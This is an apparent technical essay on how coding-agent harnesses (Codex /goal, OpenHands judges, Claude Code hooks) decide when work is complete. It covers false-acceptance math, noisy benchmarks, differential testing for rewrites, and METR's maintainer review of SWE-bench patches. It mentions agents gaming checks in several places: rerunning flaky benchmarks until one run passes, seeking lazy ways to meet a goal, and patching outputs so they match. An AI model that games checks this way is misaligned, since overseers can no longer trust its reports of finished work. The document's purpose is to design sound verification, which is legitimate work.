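Codex added the /goal command in version 0.128.0, as Willison reported on 30 April 2026 in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*. Brownell noted that two of the largest AI laboratories had released the same command within days of each other but disagreed about who may declare the work done. In Codex, the model that does the work decides. OpenAI's *Prompting* says the goal's text is both the first prompt and the completion criterion, and OpenAI's *Follow a goal* says Codex will stop when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition".

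Codex saves the goal, its status, any token budget and the amount used so far as part of the conversation's state. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and the unit in which model use is priced. When a turn ends with the goal unfinished, the harness can start another without a new message from the user. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, it can do so only if the goal is active and within budget, no other work is under way, and no user message is waiting. If an automatic turn contains no tool call, Codex holds back the next one so that the model can't use up the budget by producing only text.

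At the start of each automatic turn, the harness inserts a prompt that the user does not see. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, 60ke's study of the source code, quotes this prompt. The prompt instructs the model to treat completion as unproven, work out concrete requirements from the goal, and compare them with the current state of the project. It also forbids the model to redefine success as whatever it has already done. This audit "must prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work".

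For the login tests, a model doing a good audit would run all of test/auth, read "14 passed", check that it had not removed or weakened any test, and then call a tool that sets the goal's status to "complete". According to *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026), the tool takes only the new status, so the model does not have to attach a test report or an exit code. OpenAI wants evidence to decide whether a goal is complete, but it puts that requirement in the model's instructions, and no other part of the goal feature examines what the model found.

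The harness does prevent the model from pausing or resuming a goal. In the early version that patleeman studied, the only status the model could set was "complete". A later version, which 60ke describes, added "blocked" for work that cannot continue. The inserted text includes an instruction to use "blocked" only after the same obstacle has come up in three consecutive turns on the goal, which guards against giving up at the first difficulty. As Anthropic describes it, Claude Code's evaluator has no comparable waiting period and can return "impossible" after any turn.

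A token budget limits the run regardless of the model's opinion. When the budget runs out, the harness marks the goal as budget-limited and tells the model to summarise its progress and what remains. If 13 of the 14 login tests pass at that point, the record shows an unfinished goal. Shi stresses the difference between stopping and succeeding in *Codex Source Dive (II)*, because a developer who saw only that the agent had stopped might assume it had succeeded.

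Leaving the verdict to the working model avoids having to configure and pay for a second one. The working model also has better access to evidence than the /goal evaluator in Claude Code, since it can rerun the tests, open the files and investigate anything doubtful. But if it misread something while doing the work, it carries that misreading into the audit. The self-checking model in Liu's experiment accepted most of the faulty snapshots, although it did not have Codex's instructions.

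*How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits worked around this weakness when it used Codex to search software for vulnerabilities. Codex tended to skip parts of the code even when the goal told it to read everything, so the company built aicov, a program that records which lines Codex has read. Aicov can't tell whether Codex understood those lines, but the company no longer has to rely on Codex's claim to have read them. Before a run starts, Trail of Bits also asks Codex to look for lazy ways of meeting the draft goal, then rewrites the goal to exclude them.

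Codex users can have a program rule on the login tests through a Stop hook like the one in Claude Code. If the script exits with code 2, Codex keeps working and takes the script's error output as its next prompt. The default time limit is also ten minutes. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex ran only command hooks as of May 2026. It read prompt and agent hooks from the settings file but skipped them, so a model judge copied from Claude Code would not have run. A script that exits with code 0 must print either nothing or a structured message, because Codex treats plain text, such as an ordinary test report, as invalid output.

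### A second model in OpenHands

In OpenHands, a separate model makes the final decision on whether the agent may stop, as in Claude Code under /goal, but the developer chooses which model. In OpenHands' *Goal Completion Loop*, the agent works until it calls a tool to signal that it has finished. The harness then sends the separate model, called the judge, the objective and the conversation as plain text. The judge returns a score between 0 and 1 for the probability that the whole objective is provably done, a yes-or-no verdict, and a description of what is missing. If the verdict is no, the harness sends the description to the agent in a new message and the agent runs again.

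In the login test example, the judge should refuse the first attempt if the agent only claims that the tests pass. The missing item would be output from a test run, which the agent could supply in the next round. The judge can't run the tests, so an outdated report or one that covers too few tests could mislead it, as it could Claude Code's evaluator.

OpenHands ends the loop after ten rounds by default, with the status "capped", which a program can distinguish from "complete". If the harness can't parse the judge's reply, it counts the goal as incomplete and the agent keeps working, which is the opposite of how Claude Code's command hooks handle a broken verdict. A judge that fails this way wastes rounds, up to the cap, rather than leaving unfinished work that everyone believes is done.

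To save tokens, OpenHands leaves the agent's standing instructions out of the text it sends to the judge, reasoning that they contain no evidence about the goal. But they may contain rules. If the standing instructions are the only place where a developer forbids changes to test/auth, the judge will not know that an edit to a login test broke a rule, so the developer has to repeat the rule in the objective.

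In OpenHands' example, the worker and the judge are both GPT-5.5. According to the documentation, they should use separate connections to the model, mainly so that users can track the judge's cost. A developer who worries about shared blind spots can substitute another company's model by changing one setting.

### Cost and simplicity

A judge that rereads the transcript at every check has more to read each time. If every turn adds 5,000 tokens, a judge that checks after each of 20 turns reads 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 1.05 million tokens. The worker model reads far more, because the harness resends it the growing conversation after every tool call. In a turn with 15 tool calls, the worker reads the conversation roughly fifteen times and the judge reads it once. Anthropic also uses a small model as the judge and says its cost is typically negligible compared with the main work. An OpenHands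 judge as large as the worker costs more per reading, but the cap limits it to ten readings by default.

A command hook uses no tokens to reach its verdict, but it takes time to run. If the login tests take three minutes and Claude tries to stop ten times, the developer waits half an hour for the hook, on top of any test runs Claude starts itself. When one command can check the condition, a reproducible verdict is usually worth the wait. To shorten it, a developer can run only test/auth after each turn and the full suite at the end.

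Model judges are useful for the part of a condition that no script covers. A Claude Code user could put the login tests in a command hook and use /goal for "the changes are explained in the project's notes", and both would run after every turn. In Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, *strands.vended plugins.goal.plugin* lets the developer choose between a script and a model judge in a single setting. If the developer supplies a sentence as the goal, a model judges whether it has been met, by default the same model that does the work. If the developer supplies a function, the program runs it and builds no judge.

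### The risk from checking after every turn

A judge that rarely makes mistakes can still be likely to make one over a long job, because it rules after every turn and a single wrong acceptance ends the run. Suppose the login code remains faulty for n turns, and after each of them the judge wrongly accepts it with probability a. The judge gets one turn right with probability 1 − a, and all n of them right with probability (1 − a)ⁿ if its errors are independent. Therefore:

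Pr(the agent stops early) = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of the time (a = 2%), the chance of stopping early is 10% over 5 turns, 33% over 20 and 64% over 50. Keeping that chance below 5% over 20 turns would require a judge that wrongly accepts only about one time in 390. The transcript judge in Liu's experiment accepted 19% of the faulty snapshots. At that rate, faulty work would pass at least one of three checks 48% of the time. Liu planted those faults, however, and ordinary errors may be easier or harder to spot.

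False rejections cost much less. Suppose the login code is finished and the judge wrongly rejects it with probability r each time. At least one extra turn happens with probability r, at least two with probability r², and so on. The average number of extra turns is therefore:

r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r)

At r = 20%, finished work takes an extra quarter of a turn on average. A developer should therefore usually accept more false rejections in exchange for fewer false acceptances. If stricter instructions cut a from 2% to 0.5% but doubled r to 40%, the chance of an early stop over 20 turns would fall from 33% to 10%, while finished work would take an extra two-thirds of a turn on average. The calculation leaves out the damage an extra turn can do, since an agent told that its finished work is incomplete may change code that was already right.

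Both results assume that the judge's errors are independent from one turn to the next. They often won't be, because the same model reads mostly the same conversation each time. If a misleading statement didn't cause an error after turn 3, it probably won't after turn 4. Wrong acceptances then cluster in a few jobs, and fewer jobs stop early than the formula predicts. With an error rate of 2% at every turn, the chance of an early stop over 20 turns could range from 2%, if the judge would wrongly accept the same jobs at every turn, to 40%, if no job would ever receive more than one wrong acceptance.

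The error rate can also change during a job. Each rejection comes with a reason, and the agent may respond by producing the kind of evidence the judge asked for without fixing the fault. Faults that remain late in the job also tend to be ones the agent has not noticed, so the conversation contains fewer signs of them. One late turn with a 30% chance of wrong acceptance carries more risk than 19 earlier turns at 1% each, which have a combined chance of about 17%.

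False rejections cause far more extra runs than the formula predicts if the judge repeats the same error. A judge might reject one finished job in five and never change its verdict, perhaps because it requires a kind of evidence that the agent can't produce. In OpenHands, each of those jobs would go through nine unnecessary runs before reaching the cap of ten audits. The average would be 1.8 extra runs per job instead of the formula's 0.25, and a fifth of the finished jobs would end as "capped".

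Rerunning a script with stable tests doesn't add risk, because it returns the same verdict on the same code every time. If the tests are flaky, the risk grows with each attempt to stop, because the script reruns them and a single chance pass is enough for faulty code to be accepted.

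## Writing the check before the work, for a latency target and a system rewrite

A script with stable tests returns the same verdict every time because its author has already decided what a model judge would otherwise have to decide at every turn. The author often makes these decisions before any of the work exists. For example, the author has to choose a latency target if the job is to make a program faster, or decide what counts as the same behaviour if the job is to rewrite it in another language.

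### From "improve performance" to 120 milliseconds

In its guide to Codex goals, OpenAI gives "Improve performance" as an example of a weak goal. An agent could claim to have met it after making any part of the program slightly faster. The stronger version requires a 95th-percentile (p95) latency below 120 ms on the checkout benchmark, with the correctness tests still passing. The p95 latency is the time within which 95% of requests finish, and a benchmark is a program that sends a set of requests and measures the result. An agent that cuts p95 latency from 180 ms to 135 ms has not finished, and neither has one that gets below 120 ms but breaks a correctness test.

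A script could check this goal by running the benchmark and the tests and returning 0 only if both results are good enough. Before anyone can write that script, somebody has to make at least five decisions.

The first is the metric. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 checkouts take 80 ms and the other 100 take 400 ms. The average is 112 ms, which would pass, but p95 is 400 ms. However, p95 ignores the slowest 5% of requests. If 960 checkouts take 100 ms and 40 take five seconds, p95 is 100 ms and the check passes, even though one customer in 25 waits five seconds.

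OpenAI's 120 ms threshold is only an illustration. A real shop would need a reason for its threshold, such as evidence about when customers give up, and would need to know whether it is achievable. If an outside payment service takes 130 ms by itself, no improvement to the shop's own code will bring a checkout under 120 ms.

The workload matters as much as the latency target. A benchmark with two items in each basket and one customer at a time is a poor guide to latency in the first hour of a sale. In a fuller version of the goal, OpenAI restricts the agent to the checkout service, the benchmark's sample data and the related tests. That wording leaves unclear whether the agent may edit the sample data, which matters because smaller baskets would make the checkout look faster. A shop that wants a fixed workload should forbid edits to that data.

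The shop must also decide what the agent may not make worse. OpenAI's example protects only what the correctness tests cover. The agent could still double the memory use or slow down the search page, and if no test covers the fraud check, the agent could save 20 ms by removing it.

Finally, someone has to decide when the agent should give up. In OpenAI's fuller version, Codex stops if the benchmark cannot run or no valid approach remains. It then reports what it tried, what it found and what it would need to continue. Without such a clause, an agent may keep spending money on a target it can't reach, or meet it in a way nobody wanted.

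OpenAI leaves these decisions to the user, but suggests describing the job in plain language, having Codex draft the goal, and tightening the draft before activating it. This saves effort, but if the user accepts a proposed threshold without asking where it came from, the agent has set its own standard. One user also may not know enough to judge the whole draft. A product manager might know how long customers will wait, while an engineer who has seen the shop's traffic could better judge the workload.

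### A noisy benchmark and repeated attempts

Two runs of the same code rarely give the same latency. Other programs use the same machine, and in a benchmark of 200 requests, p95 depends on the slowest ten or so. Suppose the true p95 is 125 ms, which is too slow, and the readings follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 4 ms. About 11% of readings will then fall below 120 ms by chance. An agent that may rerun the benchmark until it passes has a 67% chance of passing within ten runs without changing any code. The same arithmetic applies to a judge that rules after every turn.

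An agent can do this without intending to cheat. Osmani (2026) warns in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* that flaky tests train an agent to rerun them instead of fixing the code. OpenAI advises users to state in the goal how to handle a flaky benchmark, but leaves the method to them.

One method is to fix the number of runs in advance and compare their average with the threshold. The table gives the chance of passing for the slow system and for a fast enough system whose true p95 is 118 ms.

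| Rule for passing | True p95 of 125 ms (should fail) | True p95 of 118 ms (should pass) |
|---|---|---|
| One run below 120 ms | 11% | 69% |
| Any of ten runs below 120 ms | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| Average of five runs below 120 ms | 0.3% | 87% |

Averaging reduces both kinds of error compared with a single run, because high and low readings partly cancel out. But it works only if the agent can't keep starting new batches. If the agent runs 20 batches of five, with a trivial edit before each new one, the slow system's chance of passing at least once rises to about 5%. The harness can prevent this by running a final batch itself after the agent reports success, and basing the result only on that batch.

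These figures assume independent readings. If the test machine is less busy at night, five consecutive readings taken then may all be low, and averaging them helps much less. Running the old and new code alternately on the same machine would show whether the machine or the code had become faster.

A check can also measure something steadier than time. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week project in which Anthropic's engineers and Claude sped up the company's chat application. Timings were too noisy to decide whether to accept a change, so Claude counted processor instructions, which don't vary in the same way. In one frequently used part of the code, the instruction count fell by 48% and the running time by 78%. An automated check then rejected any change that raised the count again.

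As those two percentages show, instructions and time do not fall in proportion. An instruction count also leaves out the time a program spends waiting for a database or a payment service, which may be most of the time a checkout takes. The shop could count instructions after every change, because the count is repeatable and related to latency, and then measure latency itself before release, even though that measurement is noisy.

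### The old system as the oracle

A rewrite seems to avoid the oracle problem, because the old program provides an answer for any input. In its guide to large code migrations, Anthropic (2026) treats a reliable check as a prerequisite, since a project without one has no exit condition. The check has to work on both versions, so the team must rewrite any tests that call internal functions of the old code. Anthropic then recommends testing the check by confirming that it passes on the original program and fails on a deliberately broken one.

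A differential test sends the same input to the old and new programs and compares their outputs. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) explains that when two programs should follow the same specification and their outputs differ, at least one must have a bug. The comparison can't show which one, so teams that rewrite a system usually decide in advance to treat the old program as correct.

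That choice can produce odd verdicts. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) examined eleven systems that use language models to translate programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. In one library, the translation gave the right result where the C code was wrong. Hassnain counted this as a defect because the C program was the oracle.

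A property test starts with a written rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates thousands of inputs to find one that breaks it. The test doesn't need an old program or a list of right answers. When the tool finds a failing input, it reduces it to the smallest case that still fails, which makes the fault easier to locate (Osmani 2026, *Agentic Verification*). Osmani recommends four common kinds of property, each of which lets some wrong code pass.

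| Property | Rule | Example in a shop's software | Wrong code that would still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip | decode(encode(x)) = x | An order saved to a file and read back is unchanged | Code that uses a file format no other program can read |
| Invariant | Some condition holds for every x | Sorting a list of orders keeps the same orders in it | A "sort" that leaves the list as it was |
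| Idempotence | f(f(x)) = f(x) | Tidying a phone number twice has the same result as tidying it once | Code that replaces every phone number with a blank |
| Equivalence | fast(x) = simple(x) | A fast search finds the same orders as a slow, simple one | Two searches with the same fault |

Properties are stronger in combination. If a sort returns the same orders it was given, and no order comes before an earlier-dated one, the list is correctly sorted by date. Few requirements are as easy to define as sorting, so the author has to judge when there are enough properties. A differential test is an equivalence property that uses the old system in place of the simple version.

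Generated inputs also help when an agent has misread the job and would write tests that repeat the mistake, because the tool will try inputs the agent never considered. But the rule can still be wrong if the same agent wrote it.

### What 3,000 agreements establish

Suppose a tool generates 3,000 random inputs, and the old and new programs agree on all of them. If they disagree on a fraction p of all such inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement is:

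(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

At p = 0.1%, this is about 5%, and it is smaller at any higher rate. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the programs disagree on at most about 0.1% of such inputs. For n inputs without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It holds because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05.

A limit of 0.1% may be too weak, because a service that handles a million requests a day could still get 1,000 of them wrong. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the team would need to run three million inputs without a failure.

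The limit also applies only to inputs chosen in the same way. Hassnain's example is Syzygy, one of the eleven translation systems. Its developers reported that a translated compression program had passed a million random inputs, each between 10 and 10 million characters long. By the rule of three, the failure rate for inputs of that kind is at most about three in a million. But the translation outputs nothing when given an empty file, while the original writes a short closing block. The random inputs could not have revealed this, since none of them could be empty.

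The inputs must be new to the agent as well. If the programs disagree on 12 of the 3,000 and the agent repairs the code until all 3,000 match, the rule of three no longer applies, because the agent has fitted the code to those inputs. The team then needs a new set of inputs. Hassnain likewise recommends comparing the outputs on inputs that the translation system did not use to repair its code.

The limit also doesn't cover differences that the comparison can't detect. A verification tool passed 21 faulty translations by a system called VERT, although in the released version it could never reach the line that compares the two programs. Following Anthropic's advice to try the check on broken code would probably have exposed this. Hassnain surveyed 34 translation systems and found only one whose check had been tested on translations known to be wrong. He tested his own checks by planting faults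 in translations. They caught between 20% and 91% of the faults, depending on the system, so a pass from the weakest check would be very little evidence that a translation is correct.

### Inputs, normalisation and approved differences

An old system can show what happened for an input, but people must still choose the inputs and decide which parts of the output to ignore and which differences to accept.

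Of the 160 defects that Hassnain found, 121 appear only on inputs that the systems' own checks never ran. All eleven systems had released faulty translations. Their checks had accepted 86 of these translations. In 81 of those cases, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would have exposed the fault.

Real traffic is an obvious source of inputs, and it exposed far more than a test suite did when Anthropic rewrote its Messages API, the service through which customers' software reaches Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week. menow.fr's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API* reports that in April 2026 the new code passed about 98% of the tests but matched the old code on only about a quarter of the inputs from real traffic. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that users of a live system often rely on quirks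 that its tests don't cover. The company moved public traffic to the new version in September.

Real traffic also has gaps. @IT's *「仕様書がない」のにテストをどう作る？*, a Japanese article on testing rewrites without a specification, points out that such traffic mostly follows everyday paths and may never reach code that runs only on 29 February. Removing personal data from it can also hide faults. In one project, the team replaced every customer's name with the same short one, so the tests no longer reproduced an error that long names had caused on printed forms.

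An agent can search for the missing inputs. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Lingamneni, 2026) describes a system that compares programs written in COBOL, a language common in old banking software, with their Java translations. When ordinary input search stops reaching new parts of the code, the system looks for the condition blocking the search. On a program that resembled real business software, the system reached 91.9% of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take at each decision. The COBOL and Java versions matched on every accepted test, but reaching a branch once doesn't show that it works for every value.

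Normalisation means removing differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces, before the comparison. Hassnain found checks with too little and too much of it in a system called RustMap. One compared complete logs and found a difference in every program, so it couldn't separate good translations from bad. Another passed a translated compression program's output through a recovery tool before checking it. The tool repaired a serious fault, 5,000 stray zero bytes at the start of every file, so the check passed even though the ordinary decompression program rejects those files.

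Anthropic's case was harder because a language model can answer the same request differently even when the software around it works correctly. According to menow.fr, the engineers ran the model once and replayed its output through the new version, so any remaining difference came from the rewritten code.

Some differences are deliberate, and Osmani recommends keeping a list of approved ones. It can be hard to agree on the entries. @IT's *レガシー移行の終盤でなぜもめる？* describes a rewrite whose requirements document called for "the same" results as the old system. The old program cut off fractions of a yen and the new one rounded them, so a few dozen results among several million differed by one yen. Settling this took six weeks. A few days went to technical discussion, and the rest went to defining "the same" and deciding who had the authority to rule on it.

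The difference affected fewer than one case in 100,000, so a random sample of 3,000 cases would have had at most a 3% chance of including an affected case.

When writing the requirements, @IT recommends deciding for each output whether it must match the old system's byte for byte, what differences the business can tolerate if not, and how fast the new system must be. Identical results are no use if an overnight job is still running in the morning. An insurance payment might have to match to the last yen, while the order of rows in an internal list might not matter. An exact match everywhere would be easy to check, but the team would have to reproduce the old system's peculiarities and maintain them for years.

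An agent shouldn't be able to add to the list of approved differences, or it could remove any failure by listing it. An agent may also make the outputs match in an unacceptable way. *Claude переписал API, через который работает сам Claude, на Rust* (2026) reports that during Anthropic's rewrite, an agent dealt with a missing tool description by copying the text into the project's files. This would have made the outputs match, but an engineer rejected the change as a temporary workaround. Engineers on that project reviewed every fix in addition to the automatic comparison.

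### A standard fixed when least is known

Setting the standard early makes it harder to change the standard to fit the result. @IT warns that teams that leave the criteria until the testing stage tend to write them to fit what they have built. Suppose the shop's agent gets p95 down to 125 ms and stalls there. The shop might raise its limit to 130 ms because customers can't notice the difference, or because it is tired of paying for the work. Somebody has to defend that change if the original number is on record. If the goal had been "improve performance", the shop could have accepted 125 ms without discussion.

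A written standard also lets outsiders dispute a verdict. Hassnain could contradict the reported successes because the eleven teams had released both the original programs and their translations.

On the other hand, people who set a standard early do so when they know least about the job. They haven't seen which cases will cause trouble, and a mistake in the script affects every run. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, had a large test suite, and its rewrite in Rust passed all of it before being merged into the main code. According to Anthropic, 19 faults introduced by the rewrite were found afterwards. A judge who reads the finished work can at least respond to something nobody expected, although a judge might have missed those faults too.

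Hassnain had the same difficulty with his own standard. He used five rules to exclude differences that should not count as defects, but he added three of them only after seeing the cases they covered. Changing a standard that late can bias it toward a particular result. However, he disclosed the change and reported that the three rules removed only 3 of 180 candidate defects, so a reader who disagrees with the rules can add those 3 candidates back.

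A team can do a trial version of a job to learn about it before setting the standard. Mike Krieger, a manager at Anthropic, used agents to translate a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript. After each of the first two complete translations, he revised the rules based on what had gone wrong, discarded the output and started again. He kept the third. His check compared the old and new programs in seven realistic scenarios. After the new program passed all seven, Claude wrote broader tests and ran them on four consecutive nights, which exposed small problems that the scenarios had missed. When people translated programs by hand, they could rarely have discarded two complete translations.

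The standard can also change after the main work has started, as long as the agent isn't the one changing it. If the shop discovers that its benchmark omits large baskets, it should add them, record the reason, and retest the earlier versions. Otherwise it can't tell whether a worse result comes from the new code or the harder benchmark.

### Grades of evidence in place of a pass

Some jobs have no suitable threshold, but people can still decide in advance how to describe the possible results. OpenAI gives the example of a goal to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a paper by Buehler, Gonon, Teichmann and Wood on whether neural networks can learn to hedge as well as strategies derived from mathematical models. Hedging means trading to offset a financial risk.

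"Reproduce the paper" would be a poor criterion. An agent can't repeat the original experiment exactly, because the paper doesn't provide the random seeds (the starting numbers that determine each random sequence), the generated training data or the saved networks. If "reproduce" only means producing similar graphs, the agent could finish with very little evidence.

OpenAI advises users to define several grades for results before the work starts, such as exact reproduction, partial reconstruction, indirect support, and blocked for lack of material. In the goal, the user then tells Codex to attempt every main result and finish with a report that keeps these grades separate.

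Codex rebuilt the pricing calculations and reproduced a reference price from a standard model of share prices. It also trained new networks, whose results resembled those in the paper. One of the paper's claims is that the learned strategy comes close to the model-based one when trading is free. OpenAI's sample entry for this claim has the status "Close approximate reproduction". The entry lists the price checks and graphs supporting that status and notes that the original training data and networks are unavailable.

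The grades prevent Codex from presenting a newly trained network as a repetition of the original experiment. But they leave more to decide afterwards than the 120 ms limit does, because the goal sets no figure for "close" and Codex has to judge it when it sees the results. For prices, the user could have set a tolerance in advance, such as 1%, and let a script apply it. The shape of a graph would be harder to reduce to a number.

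Codex can complete this kind of goal even if every claim in the paper turns out to be blocked, as long as the report is accurate. That suits a reader who wants to know how far the evidence supports the paper, but a shop that needs a faster checkout would gain little from an accurate report on why it is still slow.

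## Patches that passed the SWE-bench tests and were refused by maintainers

SWE-bench Verified, long one of the main benchmarks for coding agents, uses a standard that people fixed before any agent started work. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects, which a person resolved with a pull request that the project merged. The agent gets the issue and the old code and writes a patch, and an automated grader tests it. A score of 60% means that the agent's patches passed the tests on 60% of the tasks, which may not mean that it can resolve 60% of such issues. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers of some of these projects whether they would merge patches that had passed.

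### The review

Two of the four maintainers work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks. METR took the patches from runs by the research group Epoch AI. Five models wrote them, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, 265 that the grader had passed and 31 that it had failed. The failed patches served to check whether the grader rejected good work. It had done so on only one of the 27 issues they addressed, so the main analysis counts every patch that failed the grader as one that a maintainer would refuse.

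METR mixed in 47 of the human patches that had originally resolved the issues. It told the maintainers that some patches came from people, but not which. Maintainers saw the same issue several times during the study, in attempts by different models, but there is no sign in the data that this made them harsher.

For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any refusal, and estimated how far the patch had progressed towards being worth merging. They worked on GitHub and reviewed as they normally would, with two exceptions. They had no linter or test results, so METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader. They also ignored missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any, and this exception favoured the agents.

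### Dividing by 68%

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human patches, or 32 of 47, although their own projects had merged all of them. METR treats this as the level of noise in the review and divides each model's acceptance rate by it:

normalised rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

A model therefore scores 50% if the maintainers accept 34% of its patches. The grader's scores stay the same because every human patch passes the grader.

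The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the grader's pass rate before normalisation (standard error 2.2) and 24.2 points below it after normalisation (standard error 2.7). These gaps imply that the average model passed the grader on about 58% of tasks and satisfied a maintainer on about 23%, or 33% after normalisation.

The Decoder reported this result under the headline *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The "half" is adjusted for noise. Before that adjustment, maintainers had refused between half and two-thirds of the patches that passed the tests, depending on the model.

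The 68% figure comes from 47 patches, and the standard errors don't include its uncertainty. Sampling error alone could put the true rate between about 55% and 81%. The normalised gap would be about 16 points at 55% and about 30 points at 81%, so it is much clearer that there is a gap than how large it is.

METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes based on the grader's results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rougher because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length.

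### Whether the gap is growing

The finding on rates of improvement is weaker. After normalisation, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate, but the standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level.

| Data | Gap in points (standard error) | How much more slowly acceptance rose, in points a year (standard error) |
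|---|---|---|
| All patches, before normalisation | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| All patches, normalised | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Without GPT-5, normalised | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only, normalised | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, normalised | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only, normalised | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row, whereas the trend nearly vanishes without GPT-5 and reverses for scikit-learn.

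*Are LLMs not getting better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went further and concluded from the same acceptance rates that models had not improved at programming for over a year. A flat line predicted the rates better than a gentle upward slope, with a Brier score (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 0.0100 against 0.0129. Five models are too few to support that conclusion, and an acceptance rate can stay flat while models improve. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus the rate barely changed, but many patches that would once have failed the grader now failed only on code quality.

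### What the 68% says about human review

The maintainers refused a third of the patches their own projects had merged, so their verdicts are an imperfect standard for judging other patches. Possible causes are that the same person decides differently on another day, that two maintainers want different things, or that a project has become stricter since it merged the patch. The study can't separate these causes. The two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches, so their agreement can't be measured, and Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each. The 43-point gap for pytest may reflect the project or one demanding reviewer.

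Dividing by 0.68 also involves an assumption. Let q be the share of grader-passing agent patches that are as good as the merged human ones, and b the chance that a maintainer accepts a worse one. Then:

acceptance rate = 0.68q + b(1 − q)

The normalisation assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch (b = 0). They accepted about 39% of the agent patches that had passed the grader, which puts q, the share of those patches that were good, at 58%. If maintainers accepted one bad patch in ten, q would be 51%, and if they accepted one in five, it would be 40%. On this reckoning, the normalised scores slightly overstate the agents' performance.

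Many refusals of human patches seem to have concerned minor details. On average, the maintainers rated these patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, and about 85% of them at least 80% of the way. METR therefore repeated the analysis, counting any patch rated at least 80% of the way there as a success. The agents still scored roughly half of what the grader gave them, so objections to minor details don't explain the gap.

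A script that rejected a third of good work without explanation would be useless as a completion criterion. A maintainer's refusal is easier to tolerate because it comes with a reason, and the contributor can usually fix the problem and resubmit.

Maintainers also accept work that they should refuse. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 fixes for slow code that agents had written and maintainers had merged. When the researchers measured the fixes, 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Of the 28 fixes with tests to check, 17 had tests that also passed on the unfixed code, so those tests could not have shown an improvement. To check whether a program became faster, running a benchmark is much more reliable than reading the diff.

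### One attempt, three projects, older models

The study compares first drafts with finished work. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, while the human patches were the versions that projects had merged, in most cases after the contributors had responded to comments. METR says that it has not shown a limit on what agents can do. Better instructions or a round of review might fix many of the refused patches.

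Other limits are harder to assess. Maintainers had to judge patches by reading alone, without continuous integration (the automated checks that normally run on a pull request). Some may have recognised a human patch that their project had already merged, which would raise the 68% and make the agents look worse by comparison. The study covers three of the 12 projects and one harness, and the human patches changed only about 17 lines on average, so it provides little evidence about large features. Maintainers' standards may also change as agents write more of the code they review.

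The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Later benchmarks suggest that newer models still write code that works but is not well made. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a "basic" solve rate and a "tasteful" one, which also counts a taste judge's score and the design preferences in each task's rubric. GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate, 56.8%, but the lowest tasteful rate of four models, 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 had a basic rate of 46.5% and a tasteful rate of 29.1%. Maintainers did not decide these cases, so the relevance of the figures depends on how well the judge and rubrics reflect what maintainers want.

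### Which refusals a better test could have prevented

Some maintainers refused patches for failures in core functionality, meaning that the patch did not resolve the issue or contained a bug. A test using an input on which the patch fails would have caught the fault, but nobody had written one, and a maintainer found it by reading. Once someone has identified such an input, writing the test is usually quick, as with Gao's direct call to Django's flush command.

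Other patches resolved the issue but broke other code. Tests can catch this too, provided that one of them exercises the damaged part, and a wider suite would probably have caught some of these cases. (Some SWE-bench-style tests are themselves faulty, which is a separate problem from missing ones.)

The maintainers' third reason for refusing patches was poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did much worse on quality than the Anthropic models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in this respect. A linter can enforce some conventions, but the maintainers had no linter results, so a few of their objections may have been to problems that a linter would normally catch first.

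*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tries to automate more of the maintainers' review. Open-source maintainers built its 150 tasks for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, and wrote down what would make them refuse a patch. Programs check, by exit code, that the patch builds, passes the linter and preserves existing behaviour. A script limits which files may change and by how many lines. Another script runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail. This check would have exposed the empty tests in *Merged, Not Measured*. A model judges readability and design by reading the diff against a written prompt.

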